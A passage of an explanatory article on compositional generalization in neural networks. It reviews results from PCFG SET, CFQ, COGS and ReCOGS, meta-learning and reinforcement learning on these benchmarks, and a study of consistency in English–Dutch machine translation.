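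In the harder version, the transformer's consistency fell only to 90%, while the other two networks dropped to about 60%. These scores are hard to interpret because a network that has learned the two names separately will give the same correct answer for both without having learned that they are connected. The transformer got both answers right in 84% of all pairs.

Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs in which at least one answer was wrong. A network that gives the same wrong answer for both names cannot just have learned each meaning correctly. The answers matched in 34% of these pairs for the transformer, 14% for the LSTM and 9% for the convolutional network. The researchers concluded that none of the networks treated the two names as true synonyms. They also inferred that the convolutional network was better than the LSTM at learning a word from a few examples, and that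 the LSTM was better at recognizing a synonym. But the LSTM's five-point lead is small, and the measure is strict because it includes pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which can never match.

The harder version resembles the "jump" split of SCAN, on which the best recurrent network scored 1.2%. Here even the LSTM got both answers right in 53% of pairs, probably because the output of "swap_syn" uses ordinary symbols that the network had produced in many contexts. In SCAN, "jump" had its own output symbol, JUMP, which the network had never produced in a longer sequence. This would fit Lake and Baroni's explanation of why networks did much better with "turn left" than with "jump".

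### Localism: solving a sequence step by step

Localism means computing the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its immediate parts, smallest parts first. Arithmetic works this way, since 14 − (2 + 3) has the same value as 14 − 5. Natural language is a much less clear case, because the surrounding text often determines what an ambiguous phrase means.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described another difficulty in 1947. If the meaning of a sentence is the set of situations in which it is true, then all logical truths have the same meaning, because they are true in every situation. If localism also holds, "Peter thinks that X" and "Peter thinks that Y" must mean the same whenever X and Y are logical truths. But Peter may recognize only one of them as true.

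In PCFG SET, localism holds by design. Hupkes and colleagues tested whether the networks worked locally by making them solve each sequence in steps. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", the procedure is as follows:

1. The network receives the smallest part, "prepend B , A", and should output A B.
2. The experimenters put that output back into the sequence, which becomes "echo append C , A B". The network then receives "append C , A B" and should output C A B.
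3. The network receives "echo C A B" and should output C A B B.

They then compared the final output with the network's output for the whole sequence at once. A mistake in one of the steps did not count against the network if it gave the same wrong answer both ways. The sequences came from the ordinary test set and took five steps on average.

The two outputs matched for 59% of sequences with the convolutional network, 54% with the transformer and 46% with the LSTM. The convolutional network's lead makes sense, because it builds up its representation of the input from small neighborhoods. The transformer's result is more surprising, because it got 92% of the ordinary test set right. In at least 38% of cases, it must have been right when it processed the whole sequence at once and wrong when it processed it in simpler steps.

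### Why simpler steps made the networks worse

Hupkes and colleagues inspected 300 sequences, 100 per design, in which a network had made a mistake during the stepwise procedure. Most commonly, a network failed when it had to apply a function to a string of more than five symbols. The training inputs never contained such strings, but the stepwise procedure often creates them, because functions such as "echo" and "repeat" make strings longer.

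Hupkes and colleagues describe, for example, a network that can solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E". Both inputs have the same correct output, E E D C B A, so the network can produce it. If the network solved the first input by applying "echo" and then "reverse", it would have to reverse A B C D E E, which it fails to do in the second. They therefore suspect that networks learn "reverse echo" as a single chunk and apply it to the five original symbols.

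This would also explain much of the systematicity result, since a network that relies on chunks has no chunk for a pair it has never seen. Hupkes and colleagues don't consider chunks bad in themselves. Someone calculating 5 + 3 − 3 may well notice that the threes cancel out and skip both steps. But a network should also represent each function separately, because it may need the function in a new combination.

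To find out how general the networks' functions were, Hupkes and colleagues applied single functions to longer and longer strings. All three networks were almost perfect up to five symbols. At six, the LSTM's accuracy fell to zero in every run. The transformer still got some answers right with up to nine symbols. The convolutional network did so with up to 12 or 13, although its accuracy on "reverse" dropped almost to zero at six. Extra symbols did not reduce accuracy when they were in a string that the function discards, such as the first string after "remove_first".

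Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the LSTM may not have learned a general version of any function. For example, it may have learned to copy strings of two, three, four and five symbols as separate operations. The gradual decline of the other two networks suggests that they had learned something more general but could not apply it reliably to long strings.

The case for chunks is plausible but indirect. A network that applies "echo" and then "reverse" internally may represent the intermediate result differently from an input string. It might handle A B C D E E as an intermediate result and still fail when it reads those six symbols, because it has never read six in a row. Behavioral tests alone can't show whether this happens, and Vegner and colleagues recommend that researchers also study the computations inside the network.

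Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this for other tasks by freezing a trained network's weights and searching for the smallest set that could still perform a particular part of the task. In one experiment, an LSTM had learned to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. After they removed the weights needed for the first pair, its accuracy on that pair fell to 2%, but it still got the second pair almost entirely right, so it had apparently learned addition separately for each pair. In LSTMs and transformers trained on SCAN, they found weights that served only certain combinations of commands, although the same rules applied to other combinations. They did not examine PCFG SET, but their findings are what one would expect if networks learn chunks.

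### Overgeneralization: rules against exceptions

Children learning English sometimes say "goed" or "breaked", applying the rule for regular verbs to irregular ones. Some linguists take these overgeneralizations as evidence that people have symbolic rules in their heads, though this was a central dispute between connectionists and their critics in the 1980s and 1990s. Hupkes and colleagues likewise treat overgeneralization in a network as a sign that it has learned the rule.

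PCFG SET has no exceptions, so they added some. They gave four pairs of functions a different meaning whenever the two occurred together:

| Input | Regular answer | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| reverse echo D E F | F F E D | D E F F |
| prepend remove_first G , H , J | J H | G H |
| echo remove_first K , L M | L M M | K L M |
| prepend reverse P Q , R | R Q P | P Q Q |

The networks never saw the regular answer for these pairs, so they could produce it only by applying what they had learned about each function from other examples. Throughout training, Hupkes and colleagues recorded how often each network gave the regular answer and how often it gave the exception. The scores in the main table are the highest shares of regular answers at any point in training.

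For those scores, the number of exceptions was 0.1% of the number of times the rarer function in the pair occurred. If these functions are about as common as the four in the synonym test, that amounts to a few dozen examples per pair. Hupkes and colleagues also tried 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.5%, and the frequency made a large difference:

- At 0.5%, all three networks learned the exceptions with hardly any overgeneralization beforehand.
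- At 0.05% and 0.1%, all three began by following the rule. The transformer and the convolutional network later switched to the exceptions and rarely gave any other answer.
- At 0.01%, which may be only a few examples per pair, the LSTM and the transformer still followed the rule when training ended. Only the convolutional network learned some of the exceptions.

The LSTM had more trouble than the other models when exceptions were rare. It often stopped following the rule without learning the exception, so its answers fitted neither. It could learn exceptions when they made up 0.5%, so it seems to have difficulty combining a rule with a small number of exceptions.

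A higher peak, unlike higher accuracy, is not necessarily better. Ideally, a network would follow the rule and also learn the exceptions. By that standard, the convolutional network arguably did best, although the transformer had the higher peak.

The early phase, in which networks follow the rule, is good evidence that they can combine functions they have not seen together. At most, the transformer gave the regular answer for 88% of the exceptions, compared with 72% accuracy on the systematicity test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the tests use different pairs and the 88% is a peak during training. Still, a network that had learned only chunks could not have produced these answers. The networks probably learned a mixture of separate functions and chunks.

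Hupkes and colleagues' assumption that the later phase shows memorization is less certain. Their exceptions are themselves regular, since "reverse echo" always means "echo copy". A network could learn this as a second rule, or as the meaning of the whole phrase, without memorizing individual examples.

### What the scores do not establish

Hupkes and colleagues repeatedly caution against generalizing their results to all LSTMs, convolutional networks or transformers. They trained only three networks of each design per experiment and did not search for the best settings, such as the number of layers. Scores varied little between the three runs, which shows that they are repeatable with the same settings and data, but not that they would hold for other settings. The caution was justified. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised transformer accuracy to 96%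 on systematicity and 85% on productivity, largely by changing basic settings.

Hupkes and colleagues intended the five tests to reveal which aspects of compositionality a network has, not to set requirements that every good network should meet. For example, a translation system that processed language strictly locally would mistranslate words whose meaning depends on context. They also accepted that the tests did not cover every aspect of compositionality.

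*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) describes the five abilities as a common way to categorize tasks. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies four of them to newer neural and quantum models and leaves out localism because those models work locally by design.

PCFG SET also limits what the results can show about language, because every input follows the rules unless the experimenters add exceptions, whereas real languages are full of idioms, ambiguity and irregular forms. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much the abilities they measured matter for natural language, where neural networks were already very successful. They planned to adapt the tests to tasks such as translation.

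## Harder benchmarks and ways to pass them, 2020–2026

In the tests described so far, researchers chose which combinations to withhold. Lake and Baroni chose "jump", and Hupkes and colleagues chose four pairs of functions. Other choices might have given different scores. The inputs also looked little like ordinary English. Two larger benchmarks, CFQ and COGS, addressed these problems in different ways.

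### CFQ and compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced the experimenter's choice with a calculation. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, such as "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name. The network must turn each question into a query that would find the answer in Freebase, a public database of facts.

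A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and recorded which rules it used for each question. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. In "Who directed Inception?", the verb "directed" and the pattern "Who [verb] [name]" are atoms, and "Who directed [name]" is a compound. They argue that a good test has nearly the same atoms in training and test, in nearly the same proportions, but very different compounds. If the atoms differed too, a network might fail just because it had rarely seen a word.

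To compare two sets of examples, they use the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no items in common. The divergence is 1 − C_α, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds.

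Consider a simplified case with two question patterns, two verbs and two possible training sets:

| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed … ? | 50% | 49% | 10% |
| Did … produce … ? | 50% | 49% | 10% |
| Did … direct … ? | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| Who produced … ? | 0% | 1% | 40% |

Each pattern and each verb appears in half of the questions in all three sets, so the atom divergence is 0. With training set A, the compounds overlap by 2 × 0.5^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 ≈ 0.23, which gives a compound divergence of 0.77. With training set B, the two rare compounds add 2 × 0.01^0.1 × 0.4^0.9 ≈ 0.55 to the overlap, and the divergence drops to 0.21. With α = 0.5, the divergence would have dropped only from 0.55 to 0.43. With the low α, the measure depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often.

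Compounds vary in size, and small ones occur inside larger ones. To avoid double counting, Keysers and colleagues give little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound.

Their splitting method starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to each in turn. At every step it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes one to avoid getting stuck. The atom divergence must stay at or below 0.02. The highest compound divergence they could reach was about 0.7, according to a blog post by van Zee (2020). Because the method begins with a random example, it can produce many different splits, and they published three with maximum compound divergence.

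| Data and split | LSTM | Transformer | Universal transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, random | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 14.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| SCAN, random | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SCAN, maximum divergence | 6.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

A universal transformer uses the same weights in every layer. The networks' most common error was leaving something out. For example, the best system ignored "female" in the question about M3's spouse.

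Between these extremes, accuracy on CFQ fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11–22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for networks designed specifically for compositional generalization. But divergence does not fully determine difficulty. The three hardest splits all have divergences between 0.69 and 0.71, but the baseline scored 37%, 8% and 11% on them. A single maximum-divergence split is therefore not much more reliable as a test than a hand-picked one.

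### COGS: familiar words and new structures

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) objected that a CFQ split need not correspond to any difference a linguist would recognize. They went back to choosing combinations by hand, but limited them to ones that people are known to handle and kept them out of training completely.

In COGS, a network translates an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes "cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)", which means there is a cat, x_1, and a smiling event, x_2, whose agent is that cat. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

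The test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases. In the 18 lexical cases, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the two never occur together in training. In the three structural cases, the structure itself is new.

| Case | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: subject becomes object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Lexical: word seen only on its own | shark | A shark examined the child. |
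| Lexical: active becomes passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Structural: modifier moves to the subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Structural: more nested clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. |
| Structural: more nested phrases | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

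The networks scored 96–99% on an ordinary test set. On the 21 cases, the transformer averaged 35%, a unidirectional LSTM 32%, and a bidirectional LSTM 16%. The standard deviation across runs that differed only in their random starting point was 6 to 8 points.

Nearly all the correct answers were on lexical cases. The networks scored at or near zero on structural cases, even for sentences with three to five levels of nesting, which people can follow. A transformer five times as large did no better. When Kim and Linzen gave the networks 100 training examples of each withheld word instead of one, only the lexical scores improved.

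A network that solves every lexical case and no structural case gets 18 of 21 right, or 86%, so a network can score in the eighties while failing completely on new structures.

### Outputs that end too early

The COGS networks ended their output too soon in 90.3% of their errors on deeper nesting. Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) had already encountered this problem in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, when they trained recurrent networks on chains of up to four lookup tables and tested them on chains of five to nine.

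Ordinary attention finds an input word by its content. To find the next word this way, a network must keep some kind of count in its internal state, and beyond the training length the count reaches values the network has never used. Dubois and colleagues let the network calculate a position instead. It could move on by a whole number of words from the last position it attended to, which works the same way for short and long inputs.

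The best standard attention's score fell from 100% to 0% when the input was three tables longer than in training. The new attention did much better. Its output was correct up to the point where it stopped, and its remaining errors came from stopping too early, apparently because the decoder had learned how long outputs usually are. Harder variants of the task put the tables in reverse order or placed irrelevant tables in front. A version that combined both kinds of attention scored no more than 40% on these variants with one extra table and no more than 5% with two.

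### Better training settings

Csordás and colleagues traced the stopping problem in transformers mainly to the way they number positions. A standard transformer represents each position with its own vector, so position 40 is unfamiliar if training inputs ended at 30. Csordás and colleagues switched to relative positions, which represent how far apart two words are. They also made three other changes:

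- They trained for longer. Earlier experimenters had stopped COGS training when performance on ordinary validation data no longer improved, but performance on new combinations was still rising. Simply removing this rule raised the transformer's COGS score from 35% to 65%. Longer training on PCFG SET raised systematicity from 72% to 87% and productivity from 50% to 65%.
- They changed the relative size of the vectors for words and positions, which the network adds together. On COGS, two reasonable choices differed by 18 points.
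- They tried sharing weights between layers. A standard transformer may learn "reverse" in one layer and "echo" in the next, and then has to learn each again if they occur in the opposite order. With shared weights, every layer can perform both.

The table compares earlier results with their best transformer for each test.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72% | 96% |
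| PCFG SET, productivity | 50% | 85% |
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| SCAN, training outputs of up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| CFQ, longer outputs than in training | about 66% | 81% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 19% | 20% |

These gains mean that many early failures were due more to the settings than to transformers. The original COGS setup was so unstable that changing one random seed cut the score to 2.5%. Networks that differed this much on new combinations all scored close to 100% on ordinary validation data, so a developer could not have told them apart from those data alone.

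However, COGS and PCFG SET have no separate validation set for new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues used performance on the test combinations to find out what worked. Keysers and colleagues recommend against this because it tunes a network to one kind of novelty that its developers already know about. The new scores show what a transformer can do with suitable settings, but a developer who hasn't seen the test should expect lower scores.

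The table also shows two weaker results. Scores on CFQ's hardest splits barely changed, and the best score on SCAN's original length split, where training outputs have at most 22 actions, was only 20%. About 80% of that split's test items contain combinations that the length limit removes from training entirely, so a network that solved only the other items would score about 20%.

### How much depends on the output format

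In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) asked whether COGS measures understanding of sentences or skill at writing one notation. Many formulas can express the same meaning, but COGS counts only an exact match as correct.

A trivial change, deleting the "x_" in front of every number, raised the transformer's score from 62% to 81% on sentences where a name that training had shown only on its own appeared as an object. The next change separated deep nesting from length by joining training examples into longer ones without adding deeper nesting. The networks then handled deeper nesting far better than any published system had.

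Every earlier network of this kind had failed on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where the modifier follows the subject. In training, modifiers such as "on the plate" follow the object, so they come late in the sentence and always have high position numbers. When Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front and inserted the filler word "um" in places, the transformer's score rose from 0% to 20.5%. In a separate experiment, they added a second kind of modifier that also occurs with subjects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". This raised the LSTM's score to 55% and the transformer's to 25%. The scores rose to 89% and 83% when both kinds of modifier had the same label in the output.

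The last result is weaker evidence of generalization, because the networks had now seen subjects with modifiers. But Wu and colleagues have good reason to call the original case unfair. Someone who has only seen modifiers on objects could reasonably conclude that only objects take them, and real languages do treat subjects and objects differently.

ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, replaces the word-position numbers with random ones and counts any consistent renumbering as correct. Networks did worse with random numbers than with word positions, so the old notation had helped them as well as hurt them. On modifiers of subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%.

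Changing the notation can also change the meaning of a sentence. Another group had removed the numbered variables from COGS and reported much higher scores. Wu and colleagues point out that this version translates "A zebra needs to walk" as something closer to "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could be true when the original is false.

### Added data and specialized designs

Many researchers have instead created extra training examples, often by swapping parts between existing ones, or have built knowledge of structure into the network. Some designs with symbolic components reach 100% on SCAN, but Csordás and colleagues note that methods inspired by SCAN brought only limited gains on other datasets. Scores that Wu and colleagues collected for COGS show a similar limit:

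| System | Lexical cases | Modifiers on subjects | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with Csordás and colleagues' settings | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Network with a learned dictionary | 96% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 82% |
| Meta-learning | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| T5, a pretrained language model | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 83% |
| Specialized transformer, pretrained and tuned on samples of the test cases | 99% | 0% | 25% | 35% | 88% |

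*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues from this pattern that lexical cases only require filling slots in fixed templates, while new structures need systems that build meanings step by step, following the structure of the sentence.

Simpler methods have had mixed success. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, automatically found templates such as "_ around _ twice" in SCAN's training commands and rewrote the data with them. An otherwise ordinary transformer then scored 47.8% on the "jump" split but only about 20% on "around right". One cause was that similar commands can need different templates. For example, "turn around right" produces a different pattern of actions from "walk around right".

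### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni took another approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), keeping a standard transformer but changing how they trained it. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a network on many small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, the network receives some instructions with their correct outputs, then a new instruction to carry out. A word that means "red" in one task may mean "three times" in the next, so memorizing meanings doesn't help, and the network has to infer them from the examples and combine them.

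Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a task of the same kind. Participants saw 14 instructions in invented words, each paired with a row of colored circles, and then had to produce the circles for 10 new instructions. For example, "dax" gives a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "zup" a yellow one. "Dax fep" gives three red circles and "lug fep" three blue ones. "Zup fep" should then give three yellow circles, although "zup" had only appeared alone. This is the same problem as SCAN's "jump" split, but the learner sees only 14 examples.

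People gave the correct output about 81% of the time, and the network did so about 82% of the time when its answers were sampled from its output probabilities. Both also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word into one circle or putting the outputs in the same order as the words, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in some of the training tasks. The similarity therefore shows that a standard network can imitate human biases, but it is poor evidence that the network would develop them by itself.

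For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created the stream of tasks by shuffling the meanings of words in the ordinary training data. Errors fell to about 1% or less on the lexical tests, including the "jump" split, but the network failed on SCAN's length split and on COGS's structural cases. Shuffling meanings trains a network to handle new words, but not longer outputs or new structures. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that MLC does not automatically produce kinds of generalization that the network was not trained on. The separate meta-learning method in the COGS table shows the same pattern, with 88% on lexical cases and zero on all three structural ones.

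An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, cite MLC as evidence that networks can be as systematic as people when researchers optimize them for it. This counts against the claim that a standard network cannot be systematic at all. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted a mechanism that makes systematicity unavoidable, and MLC's systematicity depends on which tasks its designers put in the training stream.

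### Reinforcement learning on the same benchmarks

The methods above mostly train a network to reproduce the correct output one piece at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested whether rewarding whole answers instead helps, as is already common when training language models to reason. They used two pretrained language models from 2024, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (7 billion).

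First they trained each model on the correct outputs in the usual way, which is called supervised finetuning. Then the model produced eight answers to each training question, and each answer earned a reward r. The training adjusted the model according to each answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

Â = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, then μ = 0.25 and σ ≈ 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and become more likely, and the wrong ones get about −0.6 and become less likely.

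Fu and Liu compared this all-or-nothing reward with one that gives partial credit for the right elements and the right overall pattern. They used SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, all-or-nothing reward | Llama, partial credit | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, all-or-nothing reward | Qwen, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
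| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% | 52.5% | 52.1% | 73.7% | 75.3% | 77.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 46.2% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| CFQ, first maximum-divergence split | 91.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
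| CFQ, second | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| CFQ, third | 77.4% | 81.5% | 83.4% | 73.7% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, usually by one to six points. The type of reward made little consistent difference.

Reinforcement learning mostly seems to have helped the models pick correct answers that they could already produce. Fu and Liu let Llama answer each SCAN length question ten times and counted the question as solved if any answer was correct. By this measure, supervised finetuning scored 23.8% and reinforcement learning scored 23.8% or 24.4%, depending on the reward. On the first try, supervised finetuning scored 11.0% and reinforcement learning scored 18.6% or 23.9%. The supervised models' wrong answers also contained more sequences that were common in the training data, which suggests that these models relied on familiar patterns.

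The supervised scores have changed more. Transformers trained from scratch averaged about 20% on CFQ's hardest splits, while the finetuned language models average around 80%. But the finetuned models still fail on at least three quarters of the examples in SCAN's length split. Their COGS scores are all below 86%, which a model could get without solving a single structural case, so we can't tell from those totals alone whether pretraining has helped with new structures.

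### What a pass shows

Vegner and colleagues argue that researchers should first establish which of Hadley's three levels of systematicity a test requires. Quasi-systematicity adds nested clauses to the weak level, and only strong systematicity involves words in grammatical positions where they never appeared in training.

| Test | Level it requires, according to Vegner and colleagues |
|---|---|
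| SCAN, random split | probably weak |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | apparently weak |
| SCAN, length; PCFG SET, productivity | at least quasi-systematic |
| SCAN, "jump" | meant to be strong, but without nested clauses |
| COGS, all cases | strong |

By this standard, the rise from 72% to 96% on PCFG SET's systematicity test is weak evidence of human-like ability, because the functions had probably appeared in most of the same positions during training. COGS is a stricter test because it puts words in positions they did not occupy in training. But Hadley's levels depend on where each word has appeared, and they do not distinguish new structures from familiar structures with a word in a new position. A network can handle "hedgehog" in an unfamiliar position by filling in a template, and so count as strongly systematic on that case, while getting every new structure wrong. The 95% and 0% in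 the COGS table describe such a network better than any single level does.

Pretraining makes the levels of systematicity harder to apply, because nobody outside the companies that train these models knows exactly which sentences or benchmark questions were in the training data. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models whose training data the researchers control. That would exclude Fu and Liu's results, however high the scores. Vegner and colleagues also cite work from 2023 which found that different benchmarks of compositional generalization rank the same methods differently, so passing one benchmark is only weak evidence that a method would pass another.

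A second dispute is about whether behavior is enough, since all of these benchmarks score only outputs and Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. ReCOGS shows how poorly output scores can reflect a model's representations, since changing the notation without changing any meaning can turn a failure into a partial success. Vegner and colleagues add that a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome the 1988 challenge, though researchers would have to examine the network's internals to show this.

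An and Du measured how well a simple learned function can predict a small transformer's internal state for a phrase such as "jump twice" from its states for the parts. They call the size of the mistakes homomorphism error. When they added varying amounts of meaningless words to SCAN-like training data, this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training the network to reduce the error also raised accuracy (p = 0.023). The measure is weaker in the training experiment because they define the state for the whole phrase as the average of the states for its parts, which a simple function could calculate even if the network were not composing meanings at all.

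Systematic representations do not guarantee systematic behavior either. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task that required recombining hidden variables. Kobayashi's team could read the variables' values from the transformer's internal activity, but the transformer did not use them on new combinations and failed. It succeeded only after the team added a second network that received those values directly.

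## From artificial languages to real translation, 2021–2026

In SCAN and PCFG SET, a phrase means the same thing wherever it occurs, but the meaning of an English phrase can depend on its context. "Dates" in "she liked dates" needs one translation if the sentence is about fruit and another if it is about romance, and "kick the bucket" can mean either to die or to literally kick a bucket. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, argued that the artificial tests therefore reward a kind of composition that would produce bad translations.

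"The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language" distinguishes two readings of the principle of compositionality, both of which Partee's definition allows. On the local reading, a phrase's meaning depends only on its parts and how they are combined. Someone who composes locally can reuse a known phrase in any new sentence but will get idioms and ambiguous words wrong. On the global reading, the rest of the sentence may also affect what a phrase means. This covers nearly everything in natural language, but it makes the principle much less useful, because understanding a phrase in one sentence no longer guarantees understanding it in the next. A translator needs both kinds of processing and has to know when to use each.

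### The translation study

Dankers and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into Dutch, using 69 million sentence pairs from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. To study the effect of more data, they trained five networks on all of these pairs, five on 8.6 million and five on about 1.1 million. The three groups averaged 25.8, 24.4 and 20.6 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

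All training data was ordinary text, and only the test sentences varied. They were synthetic, semi-natural or natural. The synthetic sentences came from ten templates and were short and simple, such as "The poet criticises the king." The semi-natural sentences combined templates with longer phrases from OPUS, as in "The woman wants to use the Internet as a means of communication." The natural sentences came directly from OPUS.

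On SCAN, experimenters can withhold a combination from training and then check for the one correct output. Both steps are impractical with real translation data, because nobody can easily control what 69 million sentence pairs contain and a sentence has many good translations. Dankers and colleagues used consistency scores instead. Their systematicity test measures whether a phrase keeps its translation when something unrelated changes, which is a looser notion of systematicity than handling combinations that never occurred in training.

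In one version, they changed a single noun and counted the two translations as consistent if nothing differed except that word and possibly its Dutch article. In another, they joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and compared the translations of the second. For substitutivity, they used 20 pairs of British and American synonyms, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant", and compared the translations of the whole sentence.

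| Change to the input | Test sentences | 1.1 million pairs | 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the subject | synthetic | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| Noun in the subject | semi-natural | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| Noun in the first of two joined sentences | synthetic | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| Noun in the first of two joined sentences | natural | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Entire first sentence | synthetic | 53% | 76% | 82% |
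| Entire first sentence | natural | 25% | 39% | 47% |
| Synonym | synthetic | 49% | 67% | 76% |
| Synonym | natural | 37% | 52% | 63% |

Even the networks trained on the most data changed their translation of a natural sentence more than half the time when the sentence before it was replaced. Much smaller changes could also alter the translation. In "The aunts criticise the king, and the man definitely observes the mayor", replacing "king" with "father" changed the position of the Dutch word for "definitely" in the second half of the sentence.

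More training data made the networks more consistent in almost every condition. Dankers and colleagues find this somewhat contradictory, since the appeal of compositionality is that it lets a learner learn from few examples. The result also counts against the idea that the networks are inconsistent only because human translators are. If that were the cause, networks trained on more data should have learned more of the translators' variation.

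The synonym scores are low partly because many of the differences between translations were in other parts of the sentence. With the full training data and natural sentences, the two synonyms themselves got the same translation 85% of the time. Scores were lowest for rare words, with 9% for "flautist" and "flutist" in natural sentences, compared with 75% for "moustache" and "mustache".

### Which inconsistencies are mistakes

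Inconsistent translations can both be acceptable, as when a network translates "athlete" as "atleet" in one sentence and "sporter" in the next. Dankers and colleagues therefore inspected 900 inconsistent pairs from each test by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the changes involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were harmless rephrasing, 16% came from an ambiguity in the English and 6% were formatting. The share of errors fell from 59% with the smallest training set to 27% with the largest.

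So a consistency score of 47% doesn't mean that 53% of the translations were wrong. But some were, and a more local translator would have avoided some of those errors. One network translated "doughnut" correctly, but when the same sentence used the American spelling "donut", it produced "ezel", which means donkey. The networks could translate nearly all of the synonyms correctly in some context, so such errors were usually not due to missing vocabulary. Dankers and colleagues also looked for good reasons for the harmless changes, such as a shift in tone to match American spelling, and found none.

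### Idioms

For overgeneralization, the exceptions were 20 English idioms that occur at least 200 times in OPUS and usually have a non-literal Dutch translation. Dankers and colleagues saved each network at ten points during training and checked its translations for telltale words. "By heart", for instance, is "uit het hoofd" in Dutch, literally "from the head", so "hart" (heart) is a sign of a literal translation. The idioms went through three phases, which for "I knew the formula by heart" look like this:

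1. Early on, the output contains neither "hart" nor "hoofd", because the network produces little besides very common Dutch words.
2. The network has learned what "heart" means and writes "hart". At the peak, this happened in every synthetic sentence with the idiom and in about 90% of the natural ones.
3. The network begins to use "uit het hoofd", having learned that the phrase is an exception.

The height of the peak hardly depended on the amount of data, but networks trained on less data still translated more idioms literally at the end of training. When Dankers and colleagues surrounded the idioms with ten random words, the networks translated nearly all of them literally, including "out of the blue", which became "uit het blauwe". The networks had evidently not stored the idiom as a single unit with a fixed translation.

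Events happened in the same order on PCFG SET, but here the order is weaker evidence that a network has learned a rule, because the network could produce "hart" by translating one word at a time. To give the regular answer for "reverse echo", a network must combine two functions.

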